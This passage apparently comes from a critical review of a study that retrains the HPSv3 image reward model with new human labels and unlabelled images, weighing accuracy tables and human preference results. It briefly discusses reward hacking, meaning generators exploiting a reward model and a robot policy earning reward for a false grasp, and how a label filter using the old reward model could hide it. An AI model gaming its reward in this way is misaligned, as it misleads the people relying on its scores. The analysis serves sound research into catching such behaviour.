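| After adding human labels for Qwen-Image | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After the second stage | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

The new human labels clearly improved accuracy on the newer generator's images, with little loss elsewhere. To limit forgetting, the researchers removed the part of each update that conflicted with the original comparisons. This result should carry over to visual rewards for robots when the new labels are correct and the images show what matters for the task. However, the labelled images came from a new generator, not one that had learned to exploit HPSv3.

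The second stage added unlabelled images from several generators and from different points in reinforcement learning. It trained the reward model to spread its scores more widely for images made from the same prompt. But this stage also included further training on human labels and gave the model two new inputs, an estimate of the generator's ability and the current training step, so we can't attribute the gain in accuracy to the unlabelled images alone.

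A wider spread of scores doesn't prove better judgement either. When the researchers kept the images fixed and changed only the training step they gave the reward model as input, the standard deviation of its scores for one generator rose from 1.24 to 1.60. Human comparisons of Qwen-Image after training with each reward model are better evidence. Over 100 prompts, people preferred the images from training with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time.

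The researchers' method for cleaning the human labels would be a poor fit for correcting reward hacking. They discarded a label when another vision-language model and HPSv3 both disagreed with it, which reduced about 309,000 comparisons to 212,000. This removes careless answers, but also correct ones when both models make the same mistake. If a relabelling round for a robot used the same filter, with the old reward model as one of the judges, it could discard a person's correct label for a false grasp because both models had classified the grasp as successful.
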